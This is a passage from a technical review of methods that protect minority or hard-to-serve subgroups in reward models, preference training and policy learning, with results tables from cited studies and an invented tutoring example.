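Testing reward models is more direct, since their scores guide the last stage of training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 reward models predicted which of two replies people preferred. Accuracy was 4 percentage points lower on average when the text was in African American English, and the drop was significant for 12 of the models.

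However, the researchers had used software to translate these texts from standard English into African American English, and the result could sound unnatural. All 17 models gave the translations lower scores than the originals. When the researchers used pairs of texts written by people, 11 of the 17 tended to score the African American English version higher. The lower scores in the first test may therefore partly reflect awkward translation. The second test also had a weakness, because the models scored those texts without a prompt. Reward models start from pretrained language models, so any bias could have come from pretraining.

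Comparing the same model before and after each training stage is more informative. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) found that five families of models had more trouble predicting British than American English, and that this gap was larger after post-training (the stages after pretraining). These stages differed between families, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

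*Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) examined whether language models' replies move towards the user's own form of English. After post-training, none of the five models moved more than slightly towards African American English when replying to tweets written in it. But when four of them were compared with their pretrained versions, only one had clearly moved further from the user's dialect on every version of the test. The test measures style, and a reply in standard English can be just as useful.

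*DiaLLM* (2026) trained models to handle different dialects and found that supervised fine-tuning produced most of the effect. DPO and two reinforcement learning methods mostly made small, inconsistent changes. So there is good evidence that some users get worse results, but much weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is the cause.

### Preference training for the worst-served group

One way to protect a minority of raters is to learn a separate reward r_u for each group u, then choose the policy that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

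max over π of min over u of { E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) }

Here E averages over prompts and replies, and KL measures how far the policy π has moved from the original model, π_ref. A group's share of the population does not appear in this objective.

A group's share of the data still matters, because the reward model has to learn the group's preferences. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) compared fully separate reward models for each group with models that share part of the network across groups. They simulated a majority and a minority with partly overlapping preferences for film reviews and for solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows the minority's average score.

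| Minority share of data | Film reviews: separate | Film reviews: shared | Mathematics: separate | Mathematics: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true preferences, the same objective gave the minority scores of 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics. Separate models scored well below this when the minority was small, even though the objective was designed to protect it. Sharing helped most in those cases, but it did slightly worse than separate models on mathematics once the minority supplied at least 15% of the data. These scores do not measure how much the majority lost.

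Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied a similar objective to survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained Gemma-2B with a method related to DPO, giving more weight to countries where its errors were larger. They also gave the model each answer's country. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

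Ramesh and colleagues warn that protecting the worst-served group can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances the two goals. They do not quantify the loss in their main results. In the invented tutoring service, "help everyone" is the best policy for the worst-served group, because it gives hard users 1.00 instead of the 0.99 they get from "test first". With 5% hard users, choosing "help everyone" for that gain of 0.01 lowers the population average by 0.047.

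### More weight or more attempts for hard problems

The same idea can be applied to groups of problems instead of groups of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) grouped mathematics problems by how often the model had recently solved them at least once in eight attempts. One method gave more weight in training to groups with a higher loss. The other left the group weights unchanged and moved attempts between groups, keeping the average at four per problem.

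The table shows the percentage of test problems that each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size (parameters) | Standard GRPO | Changed weights | Changed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

Average accuracy on single attempts also rose on all six sets of test problems. In a separate experiment, the changed weights raised accuracy on the worst group of problems from 33.9% to 39.6%. A likely reason the average did not fall is that a model can tell problems apart by reading them, so it can get better at hard ones without getting worse at easy ones. However, the main results come from each run's best checkpoint, so they may be somewhat too favourable.

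It is also unclear which problems got the extra weight. The paper defines group 0 as the problems with the lowest success rate, but a figure caption describes this group as already solved. The loss that sets the weights is a poor measure of difficulty because it depends on the advantages, which average to zero within each set of attempts whether the problem is easy or hard.

*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training a model to succeed at least once in several attempts can reduce its chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

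Other methods also divide a fixed number of attempts unequally among problems. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) allocates them by estimated difficulty. In *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) predict the model's chance of solving each problem and choose the allocation that makes training updates least noisy.

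Allocating attempts to minimise noise does not necessarily favour the hardest problems. Panaganti and colleagues show that noise is lowest when each group gets attempts in proportion to the square root of its variance. If that variance is that of a pass-or-fail reward, it equals p(1 − p) for a problem the model solves with probability p. A problem it solves half the time would then get about five times as many attempts as one it solves 1% of the time, even though the second needs more attempts to produce a first success. If all the attempts at a problem fail, their advantages are all zero, so extra weight cannot make up for the missing success.

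## Tests of training methods meant to protect every subgroup

The simplest protection requires no change to training. Before deployment, a developer can measure the policy's value for each subgroup and use the mixture formula to calculate its average value for other plausible populations. In SimEdu, this check would have identified the DQN that failed the harder classes.

A random sample of users may contain too few members of a small subgroup for this check. In the invented tutoring service, 1,000 random users include only about 50 hard users. If individual rewards again have a standard deviation of 0.3, the predicted average for a population with 75% hard users has a standard error of about 0.032. Testing 500 users of each kind instead reduces the standard error to about 0.011.

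The check can also fail because the developer divides users by the wrong trait. Suppose motivation determines which students are hard, but the developer compares younger and older students, and 5% of each age group are hard. Under "wait", both age groups average 1.08, so the formula predicts 1.08 for any mix of ages. If 75% of the new students are hard, the real average is 0.80.

New kinds of user are also a problem, because nobody has measured their subgroup value. If existing users start to respond differently, the measured values are out of date, and reweighting them gives the wrong average. Several training methods try to prepare a policy for such changes in advance.

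### Training for the worst plausible mix

Group-robust policy learning looks for the policy with the best average under the least favourable mix of subgroups that the developer considers plausible. Mandal writes the objective as

max over π of min over p of Σ_g p_g · A_g(π), where D(p, d₀) ≤ ρ

Here d₀ is the list of subgroup shares in the training data, and p is another possible list. A_g(π) is the policy's advantage for subgroup g. D measures how far p is from d₀, and the radius ρ is the largest value of D allowed. The policy is judged on the training mix alone when ρ = 0, and on the worst-off subgroup alone when ρ is large enough to allow every mix.

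The invented tutoring service shows how the radius affects the choice, with average reward in place of A_g. If D is the KL divergence, the distance from the training share of 5% hard users to a new share h is

h · ln(h/0.05) + (1 − h) · ln((1 − h)/0.95)

All three policies earn less on hard users than on easy ones, so the least favourable mix is always the one with the largest share of hard users.

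| Radius ρ | Largest share of hard users allowed | Policy chosen | Its average at that share | Loss if the population stays at 5% hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6% | Wait | 1.076 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 17% | Test first | 1.064 | 0.0045 |
| 0.4 | 34% | Test first | 1.050 | 0.0045 |
| 1.7 | 75% | Test first | 1.013 | 0.0045 |
| 3.0 | 100% | Help everyone | 1.000 | 0.0515 |

"Test first" performs best at any radius from about 0.002 to 2.05, so the developer does not need a precise forecast of the new population. It also gives up little performance if the population stays the same. "Help everyone" gives up over ten times as much in that case, and it performs best only when the developer allows for a population made up almost entirely of hard users.

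The choice of policy depends on the score as well as the radius. Mandal notes that the method would also work if the score were a policy's gain over treating nobody. On that score "wait" always gets zero, while with 5% hard users "test first" gets −0.0045 and "help everyone" gets −0.0515. Since every radius allows the training mix, "wait" would score best at every radius. A robust method using this score guards against unnecessary tutoring but not against neglect. Mandal's main score penalises neglect by subtracting the benefit that untreated people would have received.

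### Changed shares and changed responses

Mandal's experiment tested a related method that allows for changes in the mix of recorded characteristics and does not use group labels. The simulated data imitated a Californian welfare-to-work programme, in which a policy decides who receives job training. Mandal trained policies on 1,200 people from three counties and tested them on 4,500 people from three others.

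Mandal deliberately reversed the effect of education, so the counties differed in more than their mix of people. For a person of average age with two more years of schooling than the county average, the simulator's formulas imply that job training raises the chance of employment by 36 percentage points in Riverside, a county in the training data, and lowers it by 17 points in Alameda, a test county. Reweighting the training data could not reveal this reversal, because all three training counties show the same pattern as Riverside.

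One robust method, which maximises the policy's average advantage among the 30% of people for whom it does worst, still did significantly better than standard training in test counties such as Alameda. The theory behind the method does not predict this gain, since it assumes that the effect of job training on each kind of person stays the same. The robust methods also did better in the training counties, where there was no shift to protect against, so part of their gain may come from a better search for decision trees. Mandal did not test the group-robust version, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about changed subgroup shares.

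Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, argue that changes in who the users are and changes in how they respond need different treatment. A developer can often see the characteristics of new users before making any decisions, and can then correct for the new mix directly instead of planning for the worst possible one. But nobody can see how users will respond until the outcomes arrive, so a worst-case plan makes more sense for responses.

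The method keeps the mix of people fixed and lets the distribution of outcomes for each kind of person change by a KL divergence of up to δ. It chooses the policy with the highest average outcome in the worst case. With δ = 0.1, for example, a student's 90% chance of passing could fall to 74%, and a 50% chance could fall to 28%.

Wang and colleagues point out that earlier methods allow the population and the responses to change together, which can make a policy needlessly conservative. Their narrower method did substantially better than existing ones in numerical tests.

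Guarding against too many changes can make a policy overly conservative. Suppose that in the tutoring service, tutoring gives a hard user a benefit of 0.37 but takes time worth 0.07, raising the user's reward from 0.70 to 1.00. A cautious developer might allow for the benefit falling to 0.05. A tutored hard user would then earn only 0.68, so the policy with the best worst case tutors nobody. If the benefit turns out not to have changed, every hard user earns 0.30 less than they would with tutoring.

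Protecting against changes in how people respond leads the same service to tutor fewer people, although protecting against changes in subgroup shares led it to tutor more. A developer therefore can't tell whether a method will help a hard subgroup just because it is called "robust".

### When the dynamics change

Researchers can use a robust Markov decision process to protect against changes in the transition dynamics. They define a set of possible dynamics and seek the policy whose worst result across that set is best.

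In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to simulated prostate cancer. The drug abiraterone suppresses sensitive cancer cells but not resistant ones. Pausing it lets the sensitive cells recover and compete with the resistant ones, which can control the cancer for longer. A hand-written rule called AT50 pauses treatment when PSA, a blood marker, falls below half its starting value and resumes treatment when PSA returns to its starting value.

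The researchers trained a standard policy with PPO under the expected dynamics. They trained robust policies against an adversary, a second program designed to shorten the time before the cancer progresses. In a set share of months, the adversary chose the worst of 32 variants of the dynamics, and in the rest, the simulator chose one at random. The table gives the average months before progression, out of a maximum of 65, for 1,000 simulated patients. The ranges cover three robust policies, which faced the adversary in 10%, 25% or 50% of months during training.

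| Test conditions | Standard policy | Robust policies | AT50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected dynamics | 50.35 | 48.13–48.77 | 29.58 |
| Random variant each month | 45.74 | 53.07–53.45 | 19.04 |
| Adversary chooses in 25% of months | 39.12 | 46.49–46.57 | 17.92 |
| Adversary chooses every month | 17.46 | 23.26–25.08 | 11.65 |

The robust policies lost about two months under the expected dynamics but gained six to nine under most of the changed ones. They also left fewer patients much worse off. When the adversary chose every month, 29.1% of patients under the standard policy progressed more than three months sooner than they would have with continuous treatment, compared with at most 0.6% under the robust policies.

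It is unclear how much of this benefit came from the adversary. Xie and colleagues did not train a policy on random variants without the adversary, and training on varied dynamics alone may account for much of the improvement. The amount of adversarial training made a smaller difference. When the adversary chose every month, the policy trained against it in half of the training months did only 1.7 months better than the one trained against it in a tenth of them.

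The lead mostly persisted in tests of the policies on 32 new variants, except in the most severe test. In that test, the adversary chose every month, and the largest lead fell from 7.6 months to 2.7.

Protection against one kind of change helped only partly with another. When PSA readings contained random errors of up to about 20%, the standard policy's average fell from 50.35 months to 32.96. One of the robust policies averaged 38.65 months, but a policy trained with such errors averaged 44.49. Under changed dynamics, that robust policy did better than the one trained with measurement errors.

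Yang and colleagues found a similar limit for predictors in 2023. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. The methods improved results for the worst-served subgroups under some types of subpopulation shift but not others. The cancer simulation extends that pattern to policies, although it changed the dynamics and measurements rather than the subgroup shares.

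Unlike the hand-written rule in SimEdu, AT50 did worse than every learned policy in every condition, but this depends heavily on how the simulation defines progression. In the main tests, tumour growth during a treatment break counts as progression. When only growth during treatment counted, AT50 averaged 52.60 months, while a learned policy and a rule that withheld treatment whenever the protocol allowed it both averaged 53.79.

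### Training on a broad population

A developer who doesn't know which users a policy will serve can train it on a very wide range of users. Xie and colleagues tried this with the same cancer model. They tested the policies on 32 simulated patients whose starting numbers of sensitive and resistant cells came from real patients' PSA records.

They trained some policies on random variations of these 32 patients. They trained others on a population that was constructed without reference to the 32 and had wide ranges of tumour size, initial resistance, cell growth and competition between cells. Since the patients were simulated, each policy could train on about a million of them.

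The standard policy averaged 48.59 months after broad training and 48.43 after training on variations of the test patients. Across all policy types, broad training lowered the average by at most 1.63 months. A policy can therefore do well without training data tailored to the people it will serve, at least in this simulation.

The policies had a memory of earlier PSA readings and treatments, which may explain why training on a wider range of patients reduced performance so little. Such a policy can treat everyone similarly at first and then adapt to each patient's response. The DQN trained on SimEdu's half-and-half class also became robust to harder classes, but it took up more of the typical students' time.

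However, this tested interpolation, because the broad ranges contained the growth and competition values of the 32 patients and the same equations governed both populations. The researchers' theory likewise requires a training population broad enough to include the patients of interest. It gives no assurance about patients whose cancer behaves in a way the equations leave out.

Training on varied patients also did not fully prepare a policy for changes within one patient. When the adversary chose the dynamics in a quarter of months, the standard policy with broad training averaged 33.99 months on the 32 patients, while robust policies with the same training averaged 43.31 to 44.59.

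### Choosing a policy for each arriving student

A developer can keep several policies and choose among them when a user arrives, instead of training one policy for everyone. In *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a probability tutor that 1,288 university students used over six semesters.

The tutor decided whether students should solve a problem alone, solve it with the software or study a worked example. The researchers used records from the first five semesters to sort students into four subgroups by their early behaviour in the tutor. They used importance weighting to estimate which of four policies would suit each subgroup best. Three were learned policies based on DQN, and the fourth was an expert-designed policy that chose among the formats at random. Because some subgroups were small, the researchers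 added synthetic student records to the real ones.

The next table shows average learning gains, which compare exam scores from before and after students used the tutor, adjusted for how much room each student had to improve. The sixth-semester figures are for the policy that the method selected for each subgroup, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Early behaviour | Students in earlier semesters / sixth semester | Earlier gain | Gain with selected policy |
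|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-performing subgroup | 345 / 30 | 1.9 | 17.7 (−1.7 to 37.1) |
| Largest subgroup | 678 / 92 | 0.7 | 13.6 (−5.2 to 32.4) |
| Moved rapidly between questions | 101 / 12 | −0.5 | 24.0 (10.2 to 37.7) |
| Overused hints but made many mistakes | 24 / 6 | −1.5 | 31.7 (10.1 to 53.3) |

The two low-performing subgroups appeared to gain most, but the comparison with earlier semesters could also reflect differences between the years, such as a change in the students or the teaching. The paper's intervals for these subgroups' earlier gains are wrong, since neither contains the corresponding average.

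The sixth semester allows a fairer comparison because the tutor assigned policies at random. Gao and colleagues looked at students who happened to receive the policy their method would have chosen. Among students who moved rapidly between questions, those who received the policy that standard selection methods favoured had an average gain of −11.7 (−18.1 to −5.3), far below the 24.0 in the table.

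Random assignment also meant that very few students in each subgroup received each policy. If all four policies were equally likely, about three of the 12 rapid movers and one or two of the six heavy hint users received each one. The results suggest that a policy that suits most students can be bad for a small subgroup, but they cover too few students to show that the method reliably finds a better policy.

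The researchers also tested the method in a sepsis simulator, where they could generate more data. With 5,000 past patients, policies chosen by subgroup earned an average reward of 0.149, compared with 0.123 for the best alternative. With 10,000, the averages were 0.130 and 0.129, so choosing by subgroup did not bring a consistent benefit.

### Falling back on a default

If there is too little evidence about a subgroup to choose a policy for it, the developer can leave the decision to an expert or an existing rule. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) develops a method that lets a policy treat a person, not treat them, or abstain.

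During training, the score for abstaining is the average of the two treatment outcomes plus a small bonus p. Abstaining therefore scores higher than either treatment whenever the two outcomes differ by less than 2p. In the tutoring service, with a bonus of 0.05, abstaining would score higher for easy users, for whom tutoring changes the outcome by 0.07, but not for recognisable hard users, for whom it changes the outcome by 0.30.

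In practice, a developer has to estimate these differences. The method splits the past records in two and uses one half to find the policy with the best estimated average, along with all the policies that do nearly as well. It turns each near-best policy into a version that abstains wherever that policy disagrees with the best one. It then chooses among these versions using the other half of the records.

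Sawarni and colleagues then replace each abstention with the existing policy's decision and test the combined policy on separate data. They deploy it only if a statistical lower bound shows that it beats the existing policy.

In experiments on synthetic data, the method wrongly approved a new policy at most 5% of the time, as intended. With 500 records or fewer, it did worse than picking the policy with the best estimated average and giving it the same safety test. With 1,000 or more, it found improvements more often than that simpler approach did, and the improvements were larger.

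Abstention also offers some protection against changes in how people respond to the actions. If average outcomes could shift by up to α, committing to one of two actions risks a loss of α, while choosing between them at random limits the loss to α/2. Sawarni and colleagues proved that planning for the worst such shift is equivalent to training with an abstention bonus of α/2.

The effect of abstaining on a hard subgroup depends largely on the default decision. Policies are most likely to disagree about people who are rare in the records, so small subgroups will often get the default. In SimEdu, falling back on the 85% rule would have protected D students. If the default is to wait, abstaining leaves hard users without help, and future records will still contain little evidence about helping them.

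The safety test has a similar weakness because it compares population averages. If 5% of users are hard and there is enough data, replacing "test first" with "wait" would pass the test, since the average rises by 0.0045 even though each hard user loses 0.29. Testing each subgroup separately would prevent this, but small gains would be hard to confirm. With 50 hard users under each policy, the observed gain would have to exceed about 0.10 to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level.

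### Missing labels, small groups and costs to others

Many of these methods require data on who belongs to which subgroup. Gao and colleagues avoided this requirement by forming groups from students' behaviour. Mandal's method for the worst-off 30% of people needs no groups, because it identifies those people from their recorded characteristics and estimated treatment effects. But it cannot protect a subgroup that the records do not distinguish from everyone else.

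That method also covers only shifts in which no kind of person becomes more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as common. For a subgroup that makes up 5% of the training data, it covers growth only up to 17%. To cover a shift to 75%, the developer would have to focus on the worst-off 6.7%, which leaves fewer people to learn from.

Yang and colleagues found a surprisingly effective way to choose a predictor without group labels. They measured each model's accuracy separately for each outcome and chose the model whose lowest accuracy was highest. For a model that predicts which students will fail, this means checking accuracy separately for students who failed and students who passed. The approach doesn't carry over directly to a policy, because nobody knows what would have happened to each student under a different action.

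Even with perfect labels, a method that focuses on the lowest subgroup score may respond to noise. Suppose 20 subgroups all have a true value of 1.00, and the developer tests 50 people from each. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the lowest estimate will be about 0.92 on average. Training would then put extra weight on a subgroup whose score was low only by chance.

Mandal's error bound for group-robust learning shows why small subgroups matter. Part of the bound is a weighted average of the subgroups' estimation errors. If those errors shrink with the square root of the number of records, then for a dataset with 950 easy users and 50 hard ones, this part is about three times as large for a population with 75% hard users as for the training population. Mandal advises collecting more data from minority groups or, where that is impossible, improving the estimates for them.

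Protecting one group can also make results worse for others, as happened with some worst-group preference training for language models. Yang and colleagues found that predictors with higher accuracy on the worst-served group often had lower precision, meaning that a smaller share of their positive predictions were correct. A school using such a model might identify more of the struggling students in one group but also flag more students who are doing fine.

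A developer can cap the loss in average value, then choose the policy that does best for the worst-off group within that cap. In the tutoring service, with 5% hard users and a cap of 0.01, the developer would reject "help everyone" and choose "test first". Hard users would get 0.29 of the possible 0.30 improvement, and each easy user would lose 0.02.
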